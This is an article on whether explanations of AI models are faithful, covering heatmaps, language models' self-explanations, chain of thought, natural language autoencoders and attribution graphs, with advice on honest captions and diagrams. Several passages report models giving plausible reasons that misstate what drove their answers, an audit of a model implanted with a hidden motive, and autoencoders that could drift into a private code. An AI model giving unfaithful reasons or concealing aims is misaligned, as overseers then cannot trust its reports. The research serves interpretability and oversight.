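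The study shows that trained people can accept nonsensical explanations, but it doesn't show that the charts caused this, since every participant saw charts. Some participants trusted the tools because they were popular, and many judged the model by its performance figures or their own intuition. Those who used the additive model answered questions about the charts more accurately than those who used SHAP. Kaur et al. (2024) report that several studies have since found misuse and excessive trust among both practitioners and lay users.

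### Whether pictures persuade by themselves

A stronger claim is that a picture makes an argument more convincing even when it adds no evidence. The best-known support for this came from research on brain images, which look rather like heatmaps, with patches of colour marking the active regions. In *Seeing Is Believing*, McCabe and Castel (2008) had people read short articles about brain research and rate the quality of the scientific reasoning. People gave higher ratings when the article came with a brain image than with a bar chart or no picture.

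*On the (Non)persuasive Power of a Brain Image* (Michael et al., 2013) reports ten replications of the effect, with nearly 2,000 participants. Across these and the original data, the brain image had little or no influence on whether readers agreed with an article's conclusion.

This is evidence against the idea that pictures are persuasive in general, but not against the narrower findings about charts and heatmaps. The brain images accompanied a text that already stated the conclusion, whereas a heatmap is often the only explanation of the model that a reader gets. Schuff and colleagues also measured whether people correctly read the scores that the heatmap displayed, rather than whether it persuaded them.

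The chart experiments provide little support for the stronger claim either. Kale and colleagues found no chart that reliably improved on a table of numbers. In the first experiment by Xiong and colleagues, people drew causal conclusions in their own words more often from two sentences of text reporting averages than from the scatter plot or the line chart, and at least as often as from the bar chart.

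## Explanations in fluent language

A short written explanation can suggest a cause as readily as a bar chart, and a language model can write one for any of its answers. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, warned that these self-explanations convince people but may not match the model's reasoning. They attributed this plausibility to training. A language model learns from vast amounts of human writing, and developers then train it further on people's ratings of its answers. Both steps teach it what a good reason sounds like, but neither checks the reasons it gives against its activations.

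In one of their examples, a model judges whether "David Silva took a throw in" is a plausible sentence. With "implausible" as option A and "plausible" as option B, the model chose B and explained that throw-ins are common in football and that Silva is an agile player. With the options swapped, it chose B again, which now meant "implausible", and explained that goalkeepers or defenders usually take the throws. Each explanation reads well by itself, but neither mentions the order of the options, which was the only thing that had changed.

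Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found a similar problem in models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On three classification tasks, the self-explanations largely agreed with human judgement but did not fully follow the models' decision processes. When asked for a change to the input that would alter their answer, the models sometimes suggested one that did not. A program can easily catch this fault by collecting several suggestions, running the model on each and keeping those that work. A suggestion that passes this test is a true causal claim about that input, however the model produced it.

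### Predicting a model from its own explanation

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are more optimistic. Many earlier tests planted a misleading hint in a question and checked whether the model admitted to using it. Newer models fall for such hints less often, so these tests reveal less about them. Mayne and colleagues measured simulatability instead, in four steps:

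1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a second patient from the same dataset who differs from the first in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain.
3. Another model, the predictor, sees the first answer and predicts what the model will answer for the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it.
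4. The researchers compare both predictions with the model's real answer.

They express the benefit as a share of the improvement that was possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%.

The experiment covered 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, and 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Explanations from every model improved the predictors' accuracy. Averaged over five predictors, the increase was 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which is a gain of 11% to 37%. The gain was largest for diagnosing diabetes (43%) and smallest for moral dilemmas (6%).

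Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the stated principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men. Anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight again.

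Some wrong predictions are unavoidable because a model may not always answer the same question the same way. For Qwen3-32B, Mayne and colleagues estimated that this variation would limit even a perfect predictor to a gain of 78%. The measured gain was 36%, so inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall.

### Whether the stated reason is the cause

A faithful explanation should help an observer predict a model's answers, but an unfaithful one can help too. Suppose a model bases its heart-disease answers on whether exercise brings on chest pain, but gives the patient's age as the reason. If older patients in the dataset have this symptom more often, an observer who believes the explanation will still predict some answers correctly. Changing only the age would expose the mistake. Mayne and colleagues allowed two features to change at once because models may combine features in complicated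 ways, and they used real records because artificial edits can produce medically inconsistent patients. These choices make the test more realistic but less able to distinguish a feature the model uses from one correlated with it.

To check whether any sensible explanation would have helped as much, they replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

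| Family of the model being predicted | Gain with its own explanations | Gain with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations did better in all five families, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Part of the advantage may come from reasoning that a model writes out before answering, but the Gemma 3 models, which do not produce such reasoning, also had a small advantage.

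The table also shows that models with no access to the activations behind the answer, which could only guess at the reasons, achieved about nine-tenths of the gain. Their guesses may often have been right, since different models can learn similar rules, but a gain of 36% does not mean the explanations are 36% of the way to a faithful account. The best evidence for self-knowledge is the remaining difference of 1.7 to 4.3 points.

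The questions all had two possible answers, and the models had no obvious incentive to hide their reasons. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether the results would hold for a model that was trying to conceal something.

### Reasoning written before the answer

A chain of thought is text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Each word the model produces depends partly on the words before it, so a chain of thought can influence the answer, whereas an explanation written afterwards cannot. The chain of thought may therefore be more faithful.

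*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) found the reverse for eight open models that answer questions about photographs. The researchers used an image editor to remove one object from each photograph. They measured how much the probabilities of the possible answers changed, and checked whether the model's text mentioned the object. Faithful text should mention an object more often when removing that object changes the probabilities a lot.

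On one dataset, the correlation between mentions and shifts averaged 0.30 for explanations written after the answer and 0.20 for chains of thought. On the other, the averages were 0.26 and 0.13. The correlation was higher for explanations written after the answer for every model on both datasets, and the gap was nearly as large among cases where the model gave the same answer whether it explained before or after answering.

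These correlations are weak even for the better method. The test also measures only whether the text mentions influential evidence, not whether the answer depends on the written steps. The researchers present their measures as probes of behaviour rather than proof of how a model reasons. They asked for visible step-by-step explanations and switched off the models' built-in reasoning where they could, so the results may not apply to that reasoning.

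### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) starts from the model's activations instead of asking the model for its reasons. Anthropic introduced its version in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model under study:

1. The researchers run the original model on some text and record one activation, *h*, from a layer in the middle or later part of the network.
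2. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of *h*. The activation takes the place of one word in the prompt. The verbaliser then writes a text *z*, made up of a few short passages.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that *h* came from. It receives *z* but not *h*, and produces a list of numbers, AR(*z*), as its estimate of *h*.
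4. Training adjusts both copies to bring AR(*z*) closer to *h*.

The quantity that training reduces is

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖².

The double bars with the square mean that one subtracts the two lists number by number, squares the differences and adds them up. E is the average over many activations and the texts written about them. To make the result easier to read, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues convert it into the fraction of variance explained,

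FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If always returning the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

Since *L* does not depend on whether *z* is readable or true, the two copies could in principle develop a private code, and in some early experiments the text degenerated into gibberish while the FVE went up. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give both copies a warm start before the main training, using summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads snippets of text and describes what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the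 reconstructor learns the reverse. This warm start alone usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, they also use a penalty to discourage the verbaliser from drifting from how it wrote after the warm start.

The explanations' fluent style and their talk of what a model is thinking come from a second model that guessed from the text without receiving the activations.

The researchers also checked the finished explanations for hidden codes. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. The reconstructor therefore seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words, but the explanations could still be false.

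### False details

Many of the explanations make false claims about the input, which can be checked against the text. For a text about Korean historical records, the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, divide explanations into claims and judge each one. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the text. True claims were also more likely to recur in the explanations for neighbouring words.

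The overall rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. This difference was also too noisy to identify individual false claims. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated the method on three open models and found that false claims became more common as reconstruction improved. A rising FVE therefore does not indicate that the explanations are becoming more truthful.

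Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the explanations for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur, and confirming findings by another method. They followed this advice when an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned the foreign language well before the model wrote in it, which made the researchers suspect faulty training examples. They searched the data and found prompts translated into English but paired with responses left in the original language. In another case, an explanation suggested that the model had ignored a calculator's wrong result in favour of an answer it had already computed, and attribution graphs supported this.

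These discoveries show that an NLA can tell researchers where to look. The training data and the graphs provided the confirmation.

### Editing the text to change the output

The experiment that turned "rabbit" into "mouse" tested the text more directly. If Δ is the difference between the activations rebuilt from the edited and the original explanation, the researchers changed the model's own activation to

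h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the change. At a high enough strength, the couplet no longer ended in "rabbit", though the new rhyme appeared only about half the time.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried replacing the activation entirely with the one reconstructed from the edited text. This did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where previous research had located the rhyme plan. They suggest that the plan in Opus 4.6 may matter more at a different layer or be spread over several words. Poor reconstruction could also explain why the rhyme did not change.

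Adding a "mouse" direction might make the model more likely to write "mouse" even if it had not planned to. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations at one position and added the resulting direction there. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change to the activation. Since the edit did not insert an odd number, the effect cannot come from promoting a word in the edited text.

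The result is encouraging but fragile. Small changes to the prompt altered how often the model gave even numbers, and the experiment did not appear to work with the public version of the model.

### A replication that started from false statements

If the main training pushed explanations towards the truth, it should correct a verbaliser that started with false ones. In summer 2026, another group tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using Anthropic's code. They used ordinary summaries from Claude for one autoencoder's warm start, and statements from Claude that were related to the text but entirely false for another's. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the autoencoders' claims about 1,000 new texts.

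| | Ordinary summaries | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after all training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims judged "plausible" after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims judged "plausible" after all training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The group used "plausible" to mean true of the input text, not convincing to people. By that definition, 99.3% of the second autoencoder's claims were implausible, yet it explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for the control. The control's claims were also often inaccurate, and they became less accurate with training even as its reconstructions improved.

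Training did remove some kinds of nonsense. When the group added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary in the warm start, the verbaliser soon stopped producing it. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor distinguish between activations, whereas false statements that vary with the text can help.

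A few true details may also account for most of the FVE. Claude usually quoted the snippet's last word correctly even when told to write falsehoods, and an autoencoder trained only on each summary's final paragraph, which describes the last word, reached an FVE of 0.67.

The experiment used one small and fairly old model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's run on that model. Larger autoencoders may be more accurate. The group reports that 64% of the claims about themes by Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 were true of the text, along with 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. This autoencoder was more truthful than the Qwen autoencoders but worse at reconstruction, with an FVE of only 0.61. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that the replication did not establish whether a language model is a valid judge of such claims.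 The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but only a very large judging error could explain a tenfold difference between two autoencoders with almost the same FVE.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld offer a general reason for these results. A description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Their example is the explanation that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and is the model deciding to soften bad news. The claim about words may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news, or replacing it with a false account of the state's purpose, would leave the score unchanged.

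The toy film-review classifier is the simplest example of this. Its only internal quantity is the total, which is −1.5 for the review of the film about Iran. Suppose a verbaliser writes, "The total is −1.5 because the reviewer was disappointed that the film was short." A reconstructor can read −1.5 directly from this sentence, although most of the total comes from the word "Iran". The reconstruction score is already perfect, so correcting the reason would not improve it.

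With real activations, the words about purpose may affect the reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld reply that the score then rewards those words for moving the estimate closer to the activation, which false words can do as well as true ones. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a case in which the reconstruction depended on the wording of a false claim. Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar autoencoder. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, its explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, which he took mostly as evidence that the cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good.

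Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not rely on the reconstruction score alone, so the argument applies less to their case studies than to Anthropic's announcement for general readers. In the announcement, Anthropic describes the method as "Turning Claude's thoughts into text" and counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Anthropic also acknowledges that explanations can be wrong and that claims about internal reasoning are harder to check than claims about the input.

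The steering experiments are the best reply to Šekrst and Geld, because they test what the model does. If "reward" and "penalty" were just arbitrary labels for activations, exchanging them would be unlikely to shift the answers in the direction their meanings suggest. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state is causally connected to the choice. They object that the added direction carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a new instruction that even numbers bring a penalty. On this reading, the experiment does not settle whether the original state was a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers.

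This objection seems right about the word "belief", but the experiments still support the claim that information about the reward, at that position, can influence the answer. They give weaker support to the claim that the original activation played the described role in the unedited run. Replacing the activation is a more precise test of this second claim than adding to the activation, and in the rhyming experiment the replacement worked on Haiku 3.5 but not on Opus 4.6.

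Šekrst and Geld also argue that the advice to confirm explanations by other methods is hardest to follow in the cases that matter most. Researchers can look for faulty training data behind a switch to Russian, but they have no independent record of whether a model has a hidden aim. Anthropic got around this by testing auditors on a model that researchers had given a hidden motive. AI agents with an NLA discovered the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data that had implanted it, compared with less than 3% for agents without an NLA. The explanations were useful leads, but the researchers knew the answer, whereas an auditor of an ordinary model would not know which leads were false.

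Šekrst and Geld propose that reports separate the part of an explanation that identifies a state from the part that says what the state does. They would label the second part a hypothesis until it passes an intervention, and publish the rate of false claims about the input as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims about the model's reasoning. To test a hypothesis, a researcher could edit the relevant clause and reconstruct the activation again. If the reconstruction does not change, its accuracy does not support the clause. If it does change, the researcher can add the difference to the model's activation and see whether the output changes as the clause implies. A failure would still be hard to interpret, because the explanation might be false or the researcher might have intervened at the wrong layer, as may have happened with the rhyme in Opus 4.6.

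## Designing visualisations that claim only what was tested

People who draw diagrams of a model can separate tested claims from hypotheses, as Šekrst and Geld propose for generated text, once they know where each box and arrow came from. Attribution graphs are a good example because Anthropic published the whole procedure for making them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, including how the model answers the question about Dallas.

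### From a model to an attribution graph

The boxes in an attribution graph do not represent units of the model. Those units tend to respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers train a substitute with parts that are easier to name. In a language model, attention moves information between words, and components called MLPs process the result at each word separately. The substitute keeps the attention but replaces the MLPs with a network called a cross-layer transcoder, whose parts are the features in the graph. Training minimises

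‖y₁ − ŷ₁‖² + … + ‖y_L − ŷ_L‖² + a penalty for active features,

where yₖ is the output of the MLP in layer k and ŷₖ is the transcoder's imitation of it. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each word, and a normalised error of 21.7%.

The substitute often behaves differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested a substitute for a small 18-layer model on passages that the original continued correctly but without great confidence. The substitute predicted the same next word as the original half the time.

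To study a single prompt, the researchers copy the attention weights from the original model and add error terms, fixed numbers that correct the transcoder's mistakes. The substitute model then gives exactly the same output on that prompt, but it may compute it differently. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", for example, one type of transcoder used a chain of seven steps, all of them features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer type merged these steps into the first layer. If the original model does repeat the step, the shorter graph doesn't show it.

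The arrows come from the substitute too. The strength of an arrow from a source feature to a target feature is

strength = activation of the source × weight from source to target.

A "Dallas" feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 on a "Texas" feature would have an arrow of strength 2. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input, but only because the researchers hold the attention weights fixed. The graph therefore doesn't show why the model attended to one word rather than another, which is sometimes the most important step. When asked which year the Second World War ended, the model correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature for words that follow "(B)", but didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right.

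Error terms appear in the graph as nodes with outgoing arrows but no incoming ones. When a user asked for malicious software in jumbled capital letters and the model refused, almost all the nodes on the jumbled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to those words.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. A program ranks the nodes by their direct and indirect influence on the output and removes the weakest. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for one prompt at four settings. Completeness is the share of the input to important nodes that the remaining graph accounts for.

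| Influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

They call their choice of setting arbitrary, a compromise between keeping important paths and getting a graph that people can read.

People then name the features, mostly by reading texts that activate them, and group those that seem to play the same role. "Texas" in the Dallas diagram is the name of one such group. No automatic method of grouping was good enough for every diagram, and Ameisen and colleagues describe the process as somewhat subjective. The published diagram shows only the groups they found most noteworthy. They chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour these simplified diagrams explain, because the diagrams often omit parts that are necessary but boring.

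### What the Dallas experiment tested

The simplified diagram contains two routes. One runs from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", and the other runs from the word "capital" to features that promote naming a capital. Lindsey and colleagues report that the two-step reasoning coexists with a shortcut.

They tested the diagram on the original model by suppressing one group of features at a time. When they suppressed "Dallas", the "Texas" features became less active, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model produced words that were not capitals. They then suppressed "Texas" in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" features taken from the same question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

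This is strong evidence that a representation of the state influences the answer. Many kinds of damage could stop a model from saying "Austin", but few would make it name the capital of the state the researchers had put in. The researchers also fixed the labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

The experiment doesn't establish how much the model's usual answer depends on the "Texas" step. The model might still have said "Austin" if the step had only been removed, because a shortcut also contributes to the answer. Ameisen and colleagues explain that setting features to zero is often not enough to change an output, so they set them to a negative multiple of their normal value. When they add features, they often activate them well above their typical level. Such changes show what the model can be made to do, and the caption should give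 their size.

The result also does not confirm every arrow. The researchers overwrite the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer and let the later layers run. Suppose the graph shows that A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a word. If the researchers suppress A, B will fall almost automatically, because the experiment uses the same fixed weights they used to calculate the arrow from A to B. Only the effects on C and on the word could contradict the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard the model's actual output as the most important evidence.

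Šekrst and Geld note as a further limit that the manipulated features belong to the substitute model. They still consider the experiment the best available standard, because the original model answered "Sacramento" and a bad substitute would tend to predict effects that do not appear.

### How later evaluations bear on the graphs

In a broader check on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature and compared the effect on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, so a strong influence in the graph is a fairly good sign of a real effect. But a correlation over many pairs does not confirm any particular arrow. They also made the same changes to the substitute and the original. The results were similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

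*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a September 2026 survey, found no separate audit of attribution graphs' faithfulness comparable to the audits of earlier feature-finding methods. It reports only narrower comparisons, including one showing that features with similar example texts can have different causal effects.

A circuit is a set of model components and connections that researchers take to perform a task. A common test replaces everything outside the circuit and checks whether the output stays the same. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found that, of two circuits of equal size, this test can give the higher score to the one that reproduces the normal model's behaviour less well. In some cases, such a circuit scored higher than one known to be the real mechanism. The replacement changes the conditions a circuit operates in, and circuits can respond differently to this change.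 Restoring selected signals from the normal model reversed 96 of 100 persistent errors that the researchers had picked out.

The circuit researchers find also depends on how they look for it. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) studied one model on one task, varying choices such as the prompts, the measure of success and the way of switching components off, using only options from published work. The circuits differed, though less than random circuits of the same size (an instability of 0.27 against 0.42). In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits with an overlap as low as 0.37 produced equivalent outputs, so two different diagrams may describe the same behaviour equally well. The paper recommends extracting a circuit at least three times and keeping only the connections that most of the extractions share.

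These studies show that a diagram can pass a test based on interventions and still be only one of several candidates, or be wrong, though they do not test Anthropic's graphs.

### Wording that matches the evidence

The easiest thing to change in a visualisation is its verbs. The table gives wording for a group of features called "Texas", or for an activation where the evidence comes from patching.

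| Evidence | Permitted wording | Wording that claims too much |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight or activation | "was active" (for attention, "had a large weight") | "the model used this" |
| Attribution score | "was estimated to contribute" | "caused the answer" |
| Ablation | "changed the output when removed" | "is where the model decides" |
| Activation patching | "carried the difference between these two inputs" | "is the only place the model stores this" |

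The first and third rows can conflict. Radford and colleagues found a unit in a text model, now well known as the "sentiment neuron", that responded selectively to sentiment. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reports that Donnelly and Roegiest later removed the unit and found that the network could recognise sentiment almost as well as before. A caption could accurately say that the unit was active on positive reviews, but not that the network depends on it. If an ablation has no effect, the caption should say "had no effect when removed alone", because other components may have compensated.

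The last row assumes that the researchers copied a whole activation from a real run. The Dallas swap instead used features of a substitute, at a strength the researchers chose, so its caption should only report the change: "Replacing the features labelled 'Texas' with ones labelled 'California' changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento."

### Captions, arrows and "because"

A caption should state the causal claim, including what was changed, in which model and on which inputs. "How Claude finds the capital of Texas" is too vague to test. The caption about the Texas and California features gives an intervention and a result, so another researcher could repeat the experiment and could get a different result. Leavitt and Morcos's most important recommendation follows the same principle: formulate hypotheses that an experiment could refute. They illustrate it by improving a weak hypothesis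 in stages. The first version, that units which respond to particular features are the "foundation" of a network's function, can't be tested. The final version is that removing units that respond to curves should reduce accuracy on pictures of round objects, and that the reduction should be larger for units that respond more strongly.

Even a specific caption can mislead if it uses a familiar word in an unfamiliar sense. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies transcoders to an image-generating model, measures "faithfulness" by how closely a transcoder reproduces an MLP's output. That is a reasonable measure of imitation, but it doesn't establish faithfulness to the model's mechanism, as a reader might assume. The caption should therefore say "reproduced the component's output with an error of…" and give the number.

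Designers should also draw tested and untested links differently. In the Dallas diagram, a solid arrow could mark an effect that an intervention confirmed, and a dashed line without an arrowhead could mark an estimate from the substitute. A link should count as tested only if the experiment could have contradicted it, so the link from A to B in the example above would remain dashed. Designers should use the word "because" only for links drawn as solid arrows. Readers can still tell the direction of a dashed line without an arrowhead, since attribution graphs run from the prompt at the bottom to the answer at the top.

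Researchers can test a diagram with ten groups by suppressing each group in turn, but a pruned graph with tens of thousands of connections would need too many interventions to test this way. Most of its lines should therefore be dashed to show that they are untested. The likely problem is that readers will take a dashed line to mean a weak effect. Writing "not tested" next to the line is safer than explaining the dashes in a legend.

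The support for these three practices is mainly argument. The chart experiments by Xiong and colleagues did not compare solid arrows with dashed lines.

### Showing what the picture leaves out

In *Beware the Rationalization Trap!*, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2022) argue that an explanation has to be complete as well as faithful, because people fill gaps with their own knowledge of the world. No explanation of a large network can be complete, but a designer can at least show how much is missing.

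Attribution graphs can show how much of the influence on an answer they leave unexplained. Suppose 80% of the input to an answer comes from one feature and 20% from an error term, and that 75% of the feature's input comes from words in the prompt and 25% from another error term. The graph then traces 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60 of the influence on the answer back to the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call this fraction the replacement score, and report 0.61 for one real prompt. In the example above, a designer could draw the remaining 40% as a grey box of corresponding size, labelled "unexplained". This takes little work because the program has already calculated the error terms.

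The box could mislead people who assume that the other 60% is correct. Error terms measure only where the transcoder failed to imitate the model, and a transcoder with no errors could still work differently from the model. Error terms also don't cover attention, which remains unexplained. A caption should therefore describe the 60% as "traced through the transcoder" rather than "explained".

Readers can also judge a result better when they can compare it with a control. For a heatmap, the control could be the heatmap of the same network with random weights, or the output of an edge detector, which Leavitt and Morcos recommend based on the randomisation experiments by Adebayo and colleagues. For the Dallas swap, it could be the answers after equally strong changes to randomly chosen groups of features. If these often produced "Sacramento", the effect of the "California" features would be less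 impressive. There is good experimental evidence that controls can detect bad methods, since several heatmaps looked much the same for trained and random networks. A control requires at least one extra analysis, or about 20 for a statistical test. However, a control can be too easy to beat, and viewers may mistake a visible difference from a random network's heatmap for proof that the heatmap is faithful.

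*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) adds details that should appear beside any control, including the pruning threshold and how the program chose between components with equal scores. When the researchers broke ties at random instead of by a fixed rule, the overlap between the attention components in different circuits fell sharply, so some of the overlap had come from the rule.

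Readers also need to know how the designer chose the examples. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, that the published cases are successes, and that they found planned rhymes in about half of the poems they examined. Someone who sees only the diagram about Dallas has no way to know this. It would help to add a line such as "chosen from 40 prompts, of which 10 gave a clear graph" (the numbers are invented), and to print a failure at the same size, such as the graph of the jumbled request for malicious software. Ameisen and colleagues also publish a random sample of graphs alongside their chosen ones. This protects readers better than a failure picked by the designer, who may choose a flattering one. These additions take up space and require the designer to record every attempt.

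The same applies to pictures of single units. Leavitt and Morcos repeat an example from Huszár, in which a unit responds to images of random static but the picture that activates it most is a plain grey square. A designer who showed only the square would mislead readers about nearly everything the unit responds to. Showing inputs that activate it strongly, moderately and weakly would correct this.

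### Labels on internal features

A label such as "Texas" is an inference, though it looks like a fact about the model. Designers should mark whether a person or a program wrote each label, and what they based it on. Ameisen and colleagues made many mistakes when they labelled addition features from example texts. They discovered this by plotting when each feature was active over all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For instance, they had thought that one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. No such complete check is possible for "Texas", or for features concerned with refusing requests.

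Programs can write labels faster, but Ameisen and colleagues generally found human ones more reliable. Researchers often judge a machine-written label by how well it predicts where the feature is active. Šekrst and Geld note that a label can pass this test by describing something that only co-occurs with what the feature responds to. An intervention can also help with this problem. In *Circuit-Diff* (2026), Friedman and Song edit a fact stored in a model and look for features whose role in the attribution graph changes. In their examples, these included features for the history and geography of the places involved, as well as features that detect the places' names.

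Marking the origin of labels requires record-keeping, and a note saying "human-written" may give a label more authority than it deserves. A designer could instead show the evidence, such as "active on 'Austin', 'Houston' and 'Lone Star'" (an invented example), and let readers decide whether "Texas" is a good label. It is well documented that labels are often wrong, but the claim that marking them helps readers is inferred from those errors.

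### Readers as experimenters

A display can let readers change the input or the model and see how the output changes. A reader who wonders whether the word "Iran" mattered would usually learn more from deleting it than from looking at its colour. Sevastjanova and El-Assady cite a survey of more than 200 papers on explaining language models, in which about 44% used scores for parts of the input and fewer than 1% used counterfactuals.

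Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library, *circuit-tracer*, for making attribution graphs of open models, and an interactive viewer on the website Neuronpedia. Users can also set features to any value with the library and see how the output changes. Neuronpedia has since published replications and extensions of the graphs by researchers from five organisations. For closed models such as Claude, readers depend on the interventions that the company chose to run.

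Interactive displays need computing power and maintenance, and Kale and colleagues found that some people never click on them. The display should therefore show the most important intervention before anyone clicks. People who explore freely may try many changes and remember the one that confirmed what they thought, so the display should also keep a list of every change and its result.

Designers also need to find out what readers infer. Leavitt and Morcos end their recommendations by reminding researchers that explanations are for humans and that they should verify that the explanations inform people. They cite two studies in which people tried to predict a network's answers. Heatmaps did not improve the predictions in one study and improved them only slightly in the other.

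A small test has three steps:

1. Show the display to people from the intended audience, and ask what would happen to the output if a marked part were removed.
2. Remove that part, run the model and compare its output with their predictions.
3. Ask the same question of another group who have not seen the display, to find out how much people could guess without it.

The test should include cases where the model does something people would not expect. Otherwise, readers can do well on it by relying on their own knowledge instead of the display. Asking readers whether they find the display clear or convincing would only measure plausibility.

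Sevastjanova and El-Assady argue that an explanation should be faithful, be complete, and take account of what the user already believes. If a faithful explanation contradicts a belief, the user may learn something, or may reject the explanation and invent a reason to keep the belief. If the explanation is unfaithful, a user who accepts it forms a false belief about the model, while a sceptical user learns nothing but is harmed less. In the example of the film about Iran, a designer should expect some readers to reject a correct mark on "Iran" and should show them the verdict the model gives when that word is removed. Moving the colour to "disappointed" would fit their beliefs better but make the explanation false. *Beware the Rationalization Trap!* is a position paper, and its decision tree is a thought experiment, untested on users.

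### Whether readers notice caveats

A designer might object that all this clutters the display and that nobody reads caveats. There is some evidence for the second point. Šekrst and Geld found press reports claiming that natural language autoencoders revealed the "actual thoughts" of large models, although the technical paper was careful about the method's limits. They trace this language to Anthropic's announcement and note that non-technical readers see such posts but not the papers behind them.

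This is a reason to be careful with titles and arrows, which people see, and not to rely on footnotes. Most of the practices above change or remove a claim instead of adding a warning. "Was active" takes no more room than "because", and a diagram with fewer arrows is less cluttered. If there is no space to say that an effect is untested, the designer can leave the effect out. People also copy pictures without the surrounding text, so the image itself should include the tested claim and its main limitation.

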